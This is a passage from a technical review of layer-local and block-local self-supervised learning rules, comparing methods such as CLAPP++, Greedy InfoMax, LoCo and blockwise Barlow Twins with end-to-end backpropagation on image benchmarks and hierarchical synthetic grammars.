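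This feedback makes the rule less local. No gradient passes between layers, and the signal is ordinary activity rather than an error, but the first layer's update now depends on units five layers above it. The circuit needs connections from the top layer to every other layer, and no layer can update until the top layer has responded to the other copy of the image. The rule is therefore no longer layer-local, because a layer-local loss involves only one layer. In return, the network has to store only one reference instead of one per layer. The apical dendrites of cortical neurons are also thought to receive input from distant higher areas, which fits a top-layer reference better than CLAPP's lateral one.

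*Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had already proposed sending the output error directly to each hidden layer through its own matrix of fixed random weights. In CLAPP++ with feedback, a Hebbian rule updates the corresponding matrix, and each layer's own score determines whether it learns at all. These differences matter in practice. When Wu and colleagues used fixed random feedback to train a network on CLAPP's top-layer loss, it reached only 52.3% on STL-10, more than 20 points below the original CLAPP.

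Wu and colleagues had even less success with predictive coding, another approximation of backpropagation. In this method, the activities of all the layers first settle into a compromise between the input and the loss, and the weights then learn from the remaining mismatches. With labels, predictive coding nearly equalled backpropagation on CIFAR-10 (71.9% against 72.4%). With CLAPP's loss in place of labels, it fell 20 points behind (45.6% against 65.7%), and it did about as badly with LPL's non-contrastive loss. A method that replaces backpropagation well in supervised training may therefore do so poorly in self-supervised training, though Wu and colleagues describe their versions of both methods as naive.

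### Letting feedback depend on position

The second repair applies only to convolutional networks and helped far more than the first. The original CLAPP averages each channel over the whole image before computing the score, so every position in a channel receives the same prediction, whether it shows a dog's ear or the grass behind it. Backpropagation instead sends a different signal to each position.

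CLAPP++ divides each map into square blocks, averages only within each block, and gives every pair of blocks its own part of $B_l$. The signal a block receives can then depend on the block's position and on where in the reference the activity occurred. In a four-layer linear convolutional network, this brought the updates closer to backpropagation's, and taking the reference from the top layer as well brought them closer still.

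Dividing the map into blocks makes $B_l$ very large. On STL-10, the first layer has a 96 × 96 map, which splits into 64 blocks, each 12 positions wide. With 128 channels per block, $B_1$ would have about 67 million entries, compared with 16,384 when the network averages over the whole map. All six convolutional layers together have only about 16 million weights. One can discard these matrices after training, but a brain or a chip that keeps learning would have to keep them. Wu and colleagues suggest that connections of this kind might explain some of the spatially organised wiring in the visual cortex.

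### How near the updates come

To judge the match in nonlinear networks, Wu and colleagues compared it with the best match any rule of this form could achieve. They kept the form of the local update but trained $B_l$ directly to reproduce the backpropagated gradient. This training requires backpropagation, so it is useful only for comparison.

The first test used a network of six fully connected layers, each with 512 rectified units, trained on MNIST for 20 passes through the data. On unseen images, the rule with top-layer feedback came close to the yardstick in cosine similarity, which is surprising because its $B_l$ learns to separate matches from mismatches and never receives the true gradient. Fixed random matrices gave much lower similarity. Results were similar in the convolutional network trained on STL-10, where position-dependent feedback raised the similarity, the top-layer reference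 raised it further, and the combination came close to the yardstick.

An update can be close to the yardstick and still differ from backpropagation, because even the best $B_l$ cannot reproduce the switching of individual units. Wu and colleagues concede that the remaining gap in the early layers "may appear substantial". The yardstick also isn't a strict ceiling, because it minimises the squared error rather than the angle, and because in the MNIST test the researchers measured it in a separate network trained with the idealised update. They did establish that a better way of learning $B_l$ would gain little. To get much closer to backpropagation, a rule would need a different form, such as feedback that changes with the image.

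### CLAPP++ against end-to-end training

Partial agreement might still be enough to learn good features, so Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of features learned with their rules against two end-to-end baselines in the same network. One baseline backpropagates the CLAPP++ loss from the top layer, and the other uses InfoNCE, the loss used in CPC and SimCLR.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
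|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPP++ without position-dependent feedback | 73.21 | 75.10 | 28.18 |
| CLAPP++ | 80.51 | 78.66 | 36.63 |
| CLAPP++ with the top layer as reference | 80.65 | 79.38 | 36.70 |
| CLAPP++ with both references | 81.18 | 79.62 | 37.78 |
| Backpropagation, same loss | 80.49 | 80.36 | 37.55 |
| Backpropagation, InfoNCE | 80.69 | 81.97 | 36.78 |

Position-dependent feedback adds between 3.6 and 8.5 points. Replacing the reference with the top layer's activity, which relaxes locality, adds 0.7 points on STL-10 and almost nothing on the other two datasets, so most of the improvement does not depend on that change. The best version uses two losses at every layer, one with the original reference and one with the top layer's activity.

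Wu and colleagues conclude that local learning has matched backpropagation. When both use the same loss, this holds on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but on STL-10 the best local rule is 0.7 points behind. That difference is small but larger than the variation between repeated runs. The same rule is 2.4 points behind InfoNCE on STL-10.

On CIFAR-10, the best local rule beats backpropagation with the same loss by 0.7 points. Closer imitation of backpropagation cannot explain this, because a perfect imitation would only match backpropagation's 80.49%. Part of the explanation may be the readout, a linear classifier that receives features from several layers at once. CLAPP++ trains each of those layers to distinguish images by itself, whereas end-to-end training trains the early layers only for what they contribute to the top layer. Reading from the top layer alone might favour backpropagation,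 and it would be a better test of depth.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines are also modest. They expect end-to-end training to do better in a residual network and with a nonlinear projection head, a small extra network between the features and the loss that is discarded after training. SimCLR in an 18-layer residual network had already reached 86.3% on STL-10, nearly seven points above the best CLAPP++ result. Local and end-to-end training performed about equally in one fairly shallow network. Its six layers make the test easy, because a layer's local update matches backpropagation less closely with every layer above it. The parity may also not hold on a harder dataset. According to a summary of the conference version, Wu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, where the best local rule reached 44.2%, while end-to-end training reached 48.5% with the same loss and 55.2% with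 InfoNCE.

Their comparison with other local rules also needs some correction. Wu and colleagues write that every version with position-dependent feedback beats self-contrastive Forward-Forward on all three datasets, but plain CLAPP++ is 0.09 points behind it on CIFAR-10. They also leave out SPHeRe, which scored 81.1% on CIFAR-10, level with the best CLAPP++, and 40.3% on Tiny ImageNet, 2.5 points above it. SPHeRe uses a different network and backpropagates through a small auxiliary network inside each layer, so the results are not directly comparable. On STL-10, though, CLAPP++ has the highest accuracy of the layer-by-layer methods covered so far. Wu and colleagues' earlier abstract described the advance as one in "local" self-supervised learning, but they changed this to "layer-wise" in the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

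### Searching for local rules automatically

Wu and colleagues derived their repairs from a theorem about an ideal network. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Andrea Perin, Fabio Anselmi and Stéphane Deny search for local rules by computer, without such a theory, and find short, readable formulas.

The search starts by listing every product of up to four factors, drawn from a layer's input $x$, weights $W$ and output $y$, that gives a single number, such as $|x|^2$ or $y^{T}Wx$. Each layer's loss is a weighted sum of these terms. The program trains a batch of randomly initialised networks on these losses, measures a global loss at the end, and backpropagates through the entire training run to adjust the weight of each term. It repeats this thousands of times with fresh networks. The resulting rules don't use backpropagation, although the search for them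 relies heavily on it.

Besides self-supervised learning on MNIST, Perin and colleagues tried reconstruction and classification, using only the middle row of pixels from each digit. In these two tasks, a layer's loss could include the next layer's weights and output as well as the layer's own variables. In the self-supervised task, it could include only the layer's own variables, a restriction they chose because of the results of Wu and colleagues. For comparison, Perin's group trained networks with backpropagation while keeping the early layers at their random starting weights.

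| Final loss | Discovered rule | Backpropagation | Backpropagation, early layers frozen | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 17.11 | 5.50 | 22.47 (first two) | 32% |
| Reconstruction | 1.90 | 1.27 | 3.35 (first) | 70% |
| Classification with labels | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.97 (first) | 40% |

On all three tasks, training the early layers with the discovered rules helps, but less than training them with backpropagation. In the classification task, fixing the first layer at the principal components of the data gave a lower loss (0.84) than the discovered rule did. Sanger's rule from 1989 already finds those components, so the search did not improve on it.

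In the self-supervised task, the largest terms in the first layer's loss reward agreement between its responses to two altered copies of a digit, much like the score for a matching pair in CLAPP. In the second layer, the terms that compare the two copies have the opposite sign, so the layers do not all follow one principle, whereas they do in every hand-designed rule above. When the search was allowed to use the next layer's variables in a layer's loss, the first layer's loss included terms such as $|W_2 y_1|^2$, which depends on how strongly the first layer's output drives the second. Perin and colleagues interpret these terms as a possible substitute for backpropagation's return path. Wu and colleagues derived a similar solution from theory when they let information from higher layers enter each layer's loss.

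Access to the next layer clearly helped in classification, but in reconstruction, rules limited to a layer's own variables did about as well as rules with that access. This is encouraging for learning without labels.

The search is not yet good enough to show what local rules cannot do. When Perin and colleagues gave every layer access to all the layers above it, the search found worse rules than when each layer had access only to the next one, even though the larger set of possible rules contains the smaller one. The search evidently missed better rules there, and it may have missed better ones in the self-supervised task too. The rules it found are also fragile. Perin and colleagues tested the self-supervised rule for only about as many steps as the search had used, and had to stop early on Fashion-MNIST because training became unstable. The classification rule worked only partially in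 a network with wider layers, so researchers cannot yet rely on a rule found on a small problem to work on a large one.

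## What separately trained layers keep and lose

A layer trained on its own objective gets no signal about what the layers above it could use. It may discard a detail that is useless by itself but useful in combination with others, and no later layer can recover it. This is the central objection to layerwise learning, and it holds even if every layer does well on its own objective. The most direct measurements of this loss come from supervised training. Researchers have used artificial data whose hidden hierarchy they know to study layers trained without backpropagation in more detail.

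### Measuring the loss

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split a 32-layer residual network into equal modules. Each module learned from the labels through its own classifier, and no gradient passed between modules. With the simplest classifier, the error on CIFAR-10 more than tripled as the number of modules rose from 1 to 16, which left about two layers in each.

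| CIFAR-10 error (%) | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on each module | 10.3 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| Larger classifier | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Larger classifier and reconstruction | 8.1 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 14.2 |

End-to-end training had an error of 7.4%.

Linear probes showed that features from the first module or two of the network with simple classifiers were much better for classification than features at the same depth in the end-to-end network. Later modules added very little. The end-to-end network's features kept improving with depth, most of all in the later layers, and eventually overtook those of the network with simple classifiers.

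Wang and colleagues explain this with two quantities. The mutual information $I(h, x)$ is how much a layer's activity $h$ reveals about the image $x$, and $I(h, y)$ is how much it reveals about the class $y$. Each layer sees only the output of the one below, so information about the class can never increase on the way up:

$$I(h_{l+1}, y) \le I(h_l, y)$$

It isn't easy to compute how much information $h$ holds about the image or the class in a real network. Wang and colleagues estimated the information about the image by training a decoder to rebuild the image from $h$, and the information about the class by training a new convolutional network to classify images from $h$. In the end-to-end network, information about the image fell gradually with depth while information about the class stayed the same. In the greedily trained network, both dropped sharply in the first few modules. A small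 module can't extract everything that bears on the class, and its loss doesn't reward keeping information that only later modules could use.

(These are estimates of what another network can extract, which is not quite the same as what is there. In a network without noise, $h$ is an exact function of $x$, and mutual information between the two is then ill-defined, as Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, point out.)

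The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to make each module keep enough to rebuild the image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \cdot \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{classification loss}$$

With a contrastive loss instead of the ordinary classification loss, this lowered the error with 16 modules to 12.8%. In tests of different weights in a four-module network, the first module did best with a small $\lambda_2$ and the third with a larger one, so it helps to leave specializing for the classes to later modules.

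The table suggests, however, that most of the improvement comes from the larger classifier. At 16 modules, it accounts for 8.4 points and reconstruction for another 2. Much of the damage therefore came from a poor local objective rather than from the separation of the modules as such. This is still compatible with the information account, because the simple classifier averages each channel over the whole image, so training a module with it doesn't reward preserving where things are.

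In *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024), several layerwise methods also do worse than end-to-end training. These include methods that use another kind of label-based loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class.

Layers trained without labels lose different information. A principal-component layer discards directions of low variance, and a contrastive layer discards whatever differs between two views of the same object. Measurements like those of Wang and colleagues are rare for such networks. The closest so far come from Deng and colleagues, who trained a decoder to rebuild images from SoftHebb's features and found that the rebuilt images lacked much of the original colour.

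A related explanation is that each layer gets a task of the wrong difficulty. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) attributes this argument to Parthasarathy and colleagues, who in 2024 gave each layer its own stream of images, augmented at a different strength. An early layer can't learn to ignore a change that takes several layers to undo, and training it to do so may make it lose useful detail.

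### When a feature is useless alone

A parity problem shows why a better local objective can't always fix this. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ each appear in half of the images, independently of each other, and an image's class depends on whether it contains exactly one of them.

| $a$ | $b$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the images with $a$ are in class 1, and so are half of those without it. The same is true of $b$. Now suppose a third feature, $c$, agrees with the class in three images out of four, and the first layer can pass on only two features.

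If the layer has a linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the best weights for $a$ and $b$ are zero, and only $c$ gets any weight. The layer therefore keeps $c$, and its second place could hold noise without raising the loss. No later layer can then exceed 75% accuracy, although one more nonlinear layer could have reached 100% if the first had kept $a$ and $b$. With backpropagation, once a later layer begins to combine $a$ with $b$, the error it sends back depends on both, which pushes the first layer to keep them.

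The problem remains without labels, but in a different form. The two features are independent coin flips, so nothing in a single image distinguishes them from random specks. If they belong to an object and persist from one view to the next while the specks change, a predictive rule keeps both, whether or not they are needed later. A layer with enough capacity to pass on all three features also avoids the problem, because it doesn't have to drop any. This may partly explain why widening helps greedy layerwise training rival backpropagation, as *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports for self-supervised learning.

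How much of this matters in practice depends on whether real images are more like $a$ and $b$ or more like $c$.

### A grammar with a known hierarchy

Cagnetta and colleagues built a family of artificial datasets, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which one can check exactly what each layer has learned. A grammar generates each example from the top down. A class turns into a group of high-level features, each of these turns into a group of lower-level ones, and so on down to the symbols that the network sees. Here is a tiny case:

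| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or CA |
| Class 2 | BC or AC |
| A | xy or zx |
| B | yy or xz |
| C | zz or yx |

One way to produce an example of class 1 is to choose AB, then replace A with zx and B with yy, which gives zxyy. The pairs xy and zx are synonyms because swapping one for the other never changes the class. This grammar has $n_c = 2$ classes, $m = 2$ synonyms for each symbol, groups of $s = 2$ parts, $L = 2$ levels of rules and a vocabulary of $v = 3$ symbols at each level below the classes. The experiments instead draw the rules at random, while ensuring that no group of symbols can come from two different parents.

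The classes are like objects, A to C like parts, and x to z like edges. A network that learned to treat synonyms as the same could replace each pair of symbols with its parent, halving the string's length each time, until only the class is left.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on these datasets with labels and backpropagation. A network with one hidden layer had to see a sizeable fraction of all possible strings. Convolutional networks with more layers than the grammar has levels needed only about

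$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples. With 10 classes, 8 synonyms, pairs of symbols and 3 levels, that is $10 \times 8^3 = 5{,}120$ examples out of about 21 million possible strings. A fourth level raises the requirement eightfold, to 40,960, while the number of possible strings grows to about 350 trillion.

The formula comes from counting how often strings that begin with each pair fall in each class. In the tiny grammar, strings that begin with xy or zx are in class 1 half the time, those that begin with yy or xz are always in class 2, and those that begin with zz or yx are always in class 1. These frequencies are enough to sort the six pairs into the right three groups without first learning about A, B or C. In larger grammars, the frequencies for different groups differ by only about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$ relative to their average, because each level of random choices weakens the link to the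 class. With $P$ examples, sampling noise in the frequencies is about $\sqrt{n_c m v / P}$, which equals the difference between groups when $P = n_c m^L$.

The trained networks appeared to learn this way. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed. Swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting activity from layer 2 upwards, swaps at the next level from layer 3, and so on. The networks needed the same number of training examples to become insensitive to these swaps as to reach good accuracy.

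They also constructed grammars in which every group of symbols is equally common in every class, which turns the task into a generalised parity problem. Deep networks trained with backpropagation also failed on these grammars. Their error stayed close to chance, particularly with larger vocabularies, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

So the parity objection is weaker than it seems. Backpropagation can solve a parity of two features, but in a deep hierarchy it also depends on low-level features that individually carry some information about the class, and a layer can find those without feedback from later layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that layer-by-layer training with labels learns these grammars. It trains each layer without the later ones, since untrained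 layers would only obscure the signal from the label. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for layerwise training of residual networks on another class of hierarchical data.

Greedy training with labels works here but failed for Wang and colleagues. The difference is probably that, with this grammar, a layer only has to discard which synonym occurred, and no later layer needs that information.

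### Sending the output error to every layer

*Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data* (Delrocq, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Random Hierarchy Model to compare two kinds of rules that avoid backpropagation. It considers only rules that need neither a long settling time nor a mirrored network to carry errors. One kind sends feedback from the output directly to every layer to approximate the backpropagated error, and the other gives each layer its own contrastive or non-contrastive loss. All the direct-feedback rules failed, but the layerwise rules learned the hidden hierarchy from about as few examples as supervised backpropagation.

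Delrocq and colleagues trace the failure to what they call masking, the same image-by-image switching of units that keeps the updates of CLAPP++ from matching backpropagation's exactly. Let $e$ be the error at the output and $D_k$ a diagonal matrix of the slopes of layer $k$'s units. The signals that reach layer $l$ of an $N$-layer network are

$$\text{backpropagation: } W_{l+1}^{T} D_{l+1} W_{l+2}^{T} D_{l+2} \cdots W_N^{T}\, e \qquad\qquad \text{direct feedback: } B_l\, e$$

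The layer then multiplies either signal by the slopes of its own units. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) describes this step for the direct signal. But $B_l$ stays fixed while the slopes of the later layers change with every image.

The parity problem shows why this matters. A network can solve it with two rectified units above $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\, a - b) + \max(0,\, b - a)$$

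Suppose the output is too low by the same amount for two images, one with only $a$ and one with only $b$.

| Image | Active unit | Backpropagated signal to $a$ | Direct feedback to $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 0$ | First | Increase | Same for both images |
| $a = 0,\ b = 1$ | Second | Decrease | Same for both images |

Whether increasing $a$ would help depends on $b$. A fixed matrix that receives the same error for two images produces the same signal for both, so the signal is wrong for one of them whatever the matrix's values are. Training the matrix wouldn't solve this. Rescaling the updates with statistics of the layer's activity, as the conditioned version does, presumably wouldn't either, because those statistics are averages over a batch of images.

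A CLAPP layer has no access to the later layers' slopes either, but it has its own loss to reduce, so it can learn without information about how later layers will use each unit. Its prediction signal comes from its response to a particular image, so the signal varies from image to image.

Feedback from the top layer did help in CLAPP++, a paper by the same four researchers, but that feedback works differently. Direct feedback replaces the layer's objective with a few error numbers from the output, whereas CLAPP++ keeps the layer's own contrastive loss and changes only what the layer compares its activity with.

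The result shows less about learning without labels than the paper's title suggests. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), Delrocq and colleagues used grammars in which every possible group of symbols is allowed. All strings are then equally likely, so one part of a string gives no information about the rest, and no purely self-supervised rule could learn the grammar. CLAPP succeeded because the signal that marks a pair as matching or not revealed whether the two strings belonged to the same class. The number of examples it needed grew as $m^L$, as in supervised learning. The experiment is good evidence that separately trained layers can build a hierarchy without an error signal from the layers above, but it doesn't show whether they can do so without labels.

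### Predicting features instead of symbols

Korchinski and colleagues take up that question for grammars in which some groups of symbols never occur. In the tiny grammar, xx, yz and zy are never produced as a pair, and the first pair of a string does say something about the symbol that follows it:

| First pair | Next symbol is x | Next symbol is y | Next symbol is z |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy or zx (from A) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
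| yy or xz (from B) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| zz or yx (from C) | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Synonyms have identical rows, so one can find them without labels. The algorithm that Korchinski and colleagues analyse does this at every level:

1. For each group of symbols, it counts what occurs in a neighbouring group.
2. It clusters the groups whose counts are similar.
3. It replaces each group with the name of its cluster and starts again on the shorter string.

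The third step reduces the number of examples needed. A method that always predicts the original symbols has to detect how a high-level feature affects a symbol many rules away, and each rule in between multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$. If the algorithm predicts cluster names instead, the number of rules in between is the same at every level. Korchinski and colleagues prove that about $v m^3$ examples are then enough to recover every level below the classes, however many levels there are, apart from a logarithmic factor.

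With $n_c = v = 10$ and $m = 8$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Levels | Predicting labels, $n_c m^L$ | Predicting symbols, $v m^{L+1}$ | Predicting own features, $v m^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 40,960 | 5,120 |
| 4 | 40,960 | 327,680 | 5,120 |
| 6 | 2.6 million | 21 million | 5,120 |

A learner can't tell from unlabelled strings which top-level groups share a class, so it still needs some labels at the end, but only on the order of $vm$, or 80 in this case.

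A neural version replaces counting with a small predictor network and clustering with a second network, and stacks these modules. The number of examples it needed grew roughly as $m^3$ and did not change between three and seven levels. Stopping gradients between modules, or between the predictor and the clusterer, did not change this scaling. Korchinski and colleagues call the resulting method strictly local in one place and "quasilocal" in another. By this report's definitions it is block-local, because the predictor has three convolutional layers, the clusterer has two, and each network learns by backpropagation.

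One variant kept the gradients from the clusterer to the predictor but removed the slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the targets, and the features collapsed. Outputs that are the same for every input are very easy to cluster, and the clustering loss apparently outweighed the prediction loss. Blocking the gradient from this later stage solved the problem.

The theory does not favour local learning over backpropagation, however. Korchinski and colleagues also tested data2vec, an end-to-end method that hides part of the input and predicts the network's own features for the hidden part. It also needed about $v m^3$ examples, and its features for synonyms became similar in the early layers first. An identical network trained to predict the hidden symbols themselves needed about $v m^{L+1}$. The difference comes from the choice of target, and they conclude that explicitly stacking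 such predictors is largely redundant. The result is still encouraging for local learning, because training the modules separately does not worsen this scaling.

### From the grammar to photographs

The proof makes several assumptions that suit a grammar better than a photograph. The groups of symbols have known boundaries and a fixed size, every allowed group occurs about equally often, and no group has two possible parents. The patterns of neighbours that belong to different parents must also be far enough apart for clustering to separate them. Korchinski and colleagues support this last assumption by calculating the typical distance and arguing heuristically that random rules rarely produce close pairs. As the share of allowed groups, $f$, approaches 1, the bound grows as $1/(1-f)$. At $f = 1$, the setting Delrocq and colleagues used, there is nothing to learn from. Nobody has yet reported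 whether CLAPP without the class signal reaches the $m^3$ scaling at lower $f$.

In a photograph, objects appear at any position and size and partly hide one another, so there is no fixed tree. The same curved edge may belong to a wheel, a plate or an ear, and only the surroundings show which. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on this family of models, lists such ambiguities and dependence on context among the Random Hierarchy Model's omissions. An extension in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) makes the data sparse but keeps the rule that two classes or features can never look alike. Neighbouring patches of a photograph also share lighting, focus and background, which have no equivalent in the model's grammar. These are easy to predict but reveal little about the object, so a layer with limited capacity might keep them and lose more useful features.

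Even if photographs did follow the grammar, the saving might be small. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 requires roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, assuming 10 classes, 3 levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. They consider this comparable to what modern networks need. But as the table shows, with three levels, a network that predicts its own features needs about as many examples as supervised learning, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the number of classes. The advantage would then be that the examples don't need labels.

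The closest test on photographs is an earlier experiment from the laboratory that developed CLAPP. In *Developmental plasticity rules facilitate representation learning*, Delrocq, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed CLAPP so that each unit's prediction comes from units that see neighbouring patches, much as the clustering algorithm predicts neighbouring groups. They trained six layers on STL-10 one after another, freezing each before starting the next, to imitate the critical periods when different areas of the visual cortex are most changeable. Linear probe accuracy rose with depth. The finished network also did better than one whose layers all learned at once, and needed far fewer weight changes.

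Wang and colleagues found the opposite when training with labels. In a 110-layer network cut into four modules, training each module to completion before the next raised the error from 7.3% to 8.4%. They suggest that the noisy output of modules that are still learning helps regularise the later ones. With CLAPP, a stable input seems to help more than that noise, even though a frozen layer cannot recover information it has discarded.

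## Training in blocks and widening the layers

Block-local training can limit the damage from training layers separately by dividing the network into fewer parts. Another option is to keep every layer separate and give it more units, so that it can keep more of its input. Block-local training has come within about a percentage point of end-to-end training on ImageNet. Very wide, separately trained layers have outperformed end-to-end training on CIFAR-10, but only in a small network, and partly because the end-to-end network got worse late in training.

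### Greedy InfoMax

Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, introduced Greedy InfoMax, which is CPC with a separate loss for each module of the network. They cut greyscale STL-10 images into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches. Given its features $z_t$ for one patch, each module has to pick out a patch from further down the same image among 16 patches drawn at random from the batch. The score for candidate $j$ is $u_j = z_j^{T} W z_t$, with a separate learned matrix $W$ for each distance, and the loss is

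$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{u_+}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_+$ is the score of the true patch. If the true patch scores 2 and the 16 others score 0, the module gives it a probability of 0.32 and the loss is 1.15. Raising its score to 5 raises the probability to 0.90 and cuts the loss to 0.10.

Löwe and colleagues split a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, into three modules. The probe reads 1,024 features from the third stage, so they apparently left out the fourth and last stage. If the modules follow the stages, the modules contain 10, 12 and 18 convolutional layers, rather than the 15 or more each that Journé and colleagues counted.

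| Training method, same network | STL-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy InfoMax, all modules at once | 81.9 |
| Greedy InfoMax, one module after another | 79.8 |
| CPC, end to end | 80.5 |
| Supervised, end to end | 71.4 |
| Supervised, module by module | 65.2 |
| Random weights | 27.0 |

Greedy InfoMax's lead of 1.4 points over CPC is best read as a tie, because CPC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs. Training the modules one after another cut memory use from 7.0 to 2.5 gigabytes but lowered accuracy by about two points. Löwe and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the drop, because the upper modules lack the regularising noise that Wang and colleagues also described.

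In an experiment on speech instead of images, Greedy InfoMax trained each of five convolutional layers as its own module. It identified speech sounds with 62.5% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for CPC. Both networks had a recurrent module on top that learned by backpropagation through time. Without that module, Greedy InfoMax's accuracy dropped to 50.8%.

### LoCo's overlapping blocks

Greedy InfoMax did not match end-to-end training on a harder dataset. In *LoCo*, Xiong, Ren and Urtasun (2020) applied it to ImageNet, replacing its loss with the stronger SimCLR loss, which has the same form. They split ResNet-50 into its four stages, which have 10, 12, 18 and 9 convolutional layers. Accuracy was 64.7%, compared with the 69.8% they got by training SimCLR end to end.

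Their remedy, LoCo, makes the blocks overlap. One loss trains stages 1 and 2, another trains stages 2 and 3, and a third trains stages 3 and 4, so each covers 22 to 30 layers. No gradient travels from the top of the network to the bottom, but the top can still influence the bottom over many updates. The top loss changes stage 3, which alters the gradient that the middle loss sends through stage 3 into stage 2. The resulting changes to stage 2 alter the gradient that reaches stage 1. LoCo reached 69.5%, almost the same as SimCLR.

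Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, object that this chain still amounts conceptually to a full backpropagation path. Xiong and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the chain matters less than either side of this argument assumes. LoCo also has a deeper projection head on each block. Shorter runs of 100 passes through the data separate the two changes:

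| Version | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, end to end | 65.7 |
| Separate blocks | 60.9 |
| Separate blocks, one extra residual unit in each head | 65.1 |
| Separate blocks, two extra residual units in each head | 65.8 |
| Overlapping blocks, one extra residual unit in each head | 66.2 |

The deeper head accounts for 4.2 of the 5.3 points that LoCo gains over separate blocks, and the overlap accounts for the other 1.1. With two extra units in the head, separate blocks match SimCLR without overlap. The extra units have to be convolutional, since two more fully connected layers raised the accuracy of separate blocks only to 62.3%. They also work better if they shrink the feature map. Xiong and colleagues think that early blocks have receptive fields too small for the contrastive task, and that a convolutional head bases the loss on a larger area of the image.

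A deeper head makes training less local, because the gradient has to pass through the head's layers too. The blocks still stay independent of one another.

Cutting the network into more stages widened the gap. In a version with six stages of about nine layers each, SimCLR reached 66.8%, LoCo 66.6% and Greedy InfoMax only 52.6%. LoCo's 14-point advantage over Greedy InfoMax again presumably comes from both the overlap and the deeper heads. But Greedy InfoMax needed less than a quarter of SimCLR's memory, while LoCo needed a little over a third.

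### Blockwise Barlow Twins

Siddiqui and colleagues got close to end-to-end accuracy without overlapping the blocks. They cut ResNet-50 in the same three places as Xiong and colleagues, but trained each block with Barlow Twins, a loss that needs no negative examples. Two altered copies of every image pass through the block and its head. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of images, between feature $i$ of one copy and feature $j$ of the other. The loss is

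$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is zero when every feature responds to both copies in the same way. The second is zero when different features are uncorrelated, which prevents collapse much as LPL's decorrelation term does. With 8,192 features in the head's output, the second sum has about 67 million terms and the first only 8,192, so $\lambda$ has to be small, usually 0.0051.

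The blocks reached nearly the accuracy of end-to-end training in several steps, each building on the one before:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Four blocks, one after another | 67.12 |
| Four blocks at once | 68.84 |
| Expansion to 2,048 channels before each loss | 70.15 |
| Noise added to the input of each block | 70.48 |
| End to end | 71.57 |

The final gap is 1.1 points. The end-to-end figure is a fair baseline for this training recipe, but *Barlow Twins* (2021) reported a higher one, 73.2%, for the same network, presumably because the network was trained for more than the 300 passes through the data that Siddiqui and colleagues used. They found similarly small gaps with SimCLR's loss and with VICReg, another non-contrastive loss. Xiong and colleagues had lost five points with SimCLR's loss and the same cuts, probably because their heads were much smaller.

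When Siddiqui and colleagues trained only the top block and left those below it untrained, accuracy fell further behind that of the fully trained network with each block they added. Random lower blocks therefore cannot explain the fully trained network's result, and that network passes both tests for a useful hierarchy at the level of blocks.

Most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the first block. In sequential training, replacing it with a first block taken from an end-to-end network raised accuracy from 67.12% to 70.07%. In simultaneous training, merging the first two blocks raised it from 68.84% to 70.14%. Improving how the first block is trained is hard, because changes that made its features better for classification tended to make the finished network worse. Training with labels had this effect, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Larger filters in the expansion step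 did too, which is somewhat at odds with Xiong and colleagues' explanation, since larger filters also make the training loss depend on more of the image.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried giving early blocks easier tasks. The first block saw only colour changes, the second also saw small crops, and the last two saw the full set of alterations. Accuracy dropped, which counts against the idea that layers fail because their tasks are too hard. However, Siddiqui and colleagues suspect they did not tune the schedule well enough.

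### How short a block can be

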